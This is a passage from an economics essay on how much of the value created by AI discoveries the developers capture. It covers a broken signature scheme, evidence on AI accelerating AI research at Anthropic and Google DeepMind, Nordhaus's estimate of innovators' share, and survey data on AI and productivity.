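The low estimate barely covers the cost of the AI, while the middle one is 350 times as much. None of the estimates includes the damage from forged signatures, which could exceed the cost of replacement. On the other hand, the government might have chosen a different scheme anyway, or HAWK's designers might have been able to repair it with larger keys. The middle estimate seems more plausible than either extreme, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it.

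Anthropic could hardly have charged the people who benefited, since nobody knows who would have used HAWK. A criminal who kept the flaw secret until banks relied on the scheme might have made a fortune at their expense. Security research therefore has the opposite problem to a trading contest, because the work that helps society most may earn its finder least. A company can still charge for examining a particular customer's systems, because that customer gets most of the benefit.

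AI could also make security more expensive. The blog vitalik.eth mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, a widely used type of cryptography. The attack would make it possible, though very expensive, to break some real systems. Finding a flaw saves money if the system hasn't been deployed yet, but otherwise everyone may have to replace what they have. That may be better than leaving the flaw for criminals to find, but it isn't a clear gain if nobody else would have found it.

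### When AI speeds up AI research

A better way to train AI can improve every later model and every copy of it, and those models may then find further improvements. The return depends heavily on whether better models speed up research more than harder-to-find ideas slow it down. Suppose the first year's worth of progress takes 12 months. If each year's worth makes further research 20% faster, the second takes 10 months, the third takes 8.3, and five years' worth takes 43 months instead of 60. If research instead slows by 10% each time, the same progress takes 75 months.

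The developer can also keep much of this return without selling the discovery. OpenAI is projected to spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026, so a method that produced the same results with 10% less compute would save it $1.9 billion a year. If the developer kept the method secret, its models might also stay ahead of its rivals' for longer, unless the rivals found similar methods.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence that this has begun. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. A laboratory that kept up this pace for a year would make two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which would put it a year ahead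 of a rival that started level with it and had not sped up.

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration that same October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. This is roughly what Jones's model predicts for a laboratory that has automated only some research tasks.

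Both reports could be accurate, because they cover different companies and use different measures. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where AI has improved fastest, so an index that covers more kinds of work could rise more slowly. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

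The companies' later statements don't settle the matter. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Later that month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Both companies benefit from appearing ahead, but both may also want to reassure regulators, so it is hard to tell in which direction their statements are biased.

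### Two per cent

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used American data on profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They kept about 7% at first, and competition then reduced their profits by about a fifth each year.

For example, suppose an innovation is worth $100 million a year forever. The innovator earns $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. If we discount future money by 9% a year, the innovation is worth about $1.1 billion today and the innovator's profits are worth $24 million. The rest goes to customers, workers and other companies.

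The recent proofs show how quickly competition can arrive. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different. The question, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A developer hoping to sell the answer would have had a monopoly for a few hours. Harvey expects models with such abilities to become cheap and perhaps free, which would also reduce what developers can charge for access.

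Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and he inferred it from overall profits instead of following individual inventions. A drug company with a strong patent may keep far more than 2% of the value it creates, and the discoverer of a theorem usually keeps nothing. If Anthropic had kept 2.2% of the middle estimate for HAWK, it would have earned about $770,000, nearly eight times what it spent, but it gave the result away. A company that earns $1 billion in profit has also not necessarily created the $45 billion of value that the 2.2% figure would imply, because some of its profit may come from winning customers away from a similar product.

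### Looking for AI in the productivity figures

If users keep most of the value, companies should eventually produce more per hour of work. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

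A 1.4% gain in an economy the size of America's, which produces about $30 trillion a year, is worth about $420 billion a year. It would still be hard to see in national statistics, because spread over three years it adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

The survey came out in February, before most of the year's superhuman results. Studies of scientists have found clearer signs of change, such as hours saved and more projects started, but not yet more finished papers. Neither the Riemann proof nor the new Fourier algorithm could have had much effect on productivity by December 2026. A faster way of doing AI research might raise productivity, but only after it led to better models and companies then found uses for them.
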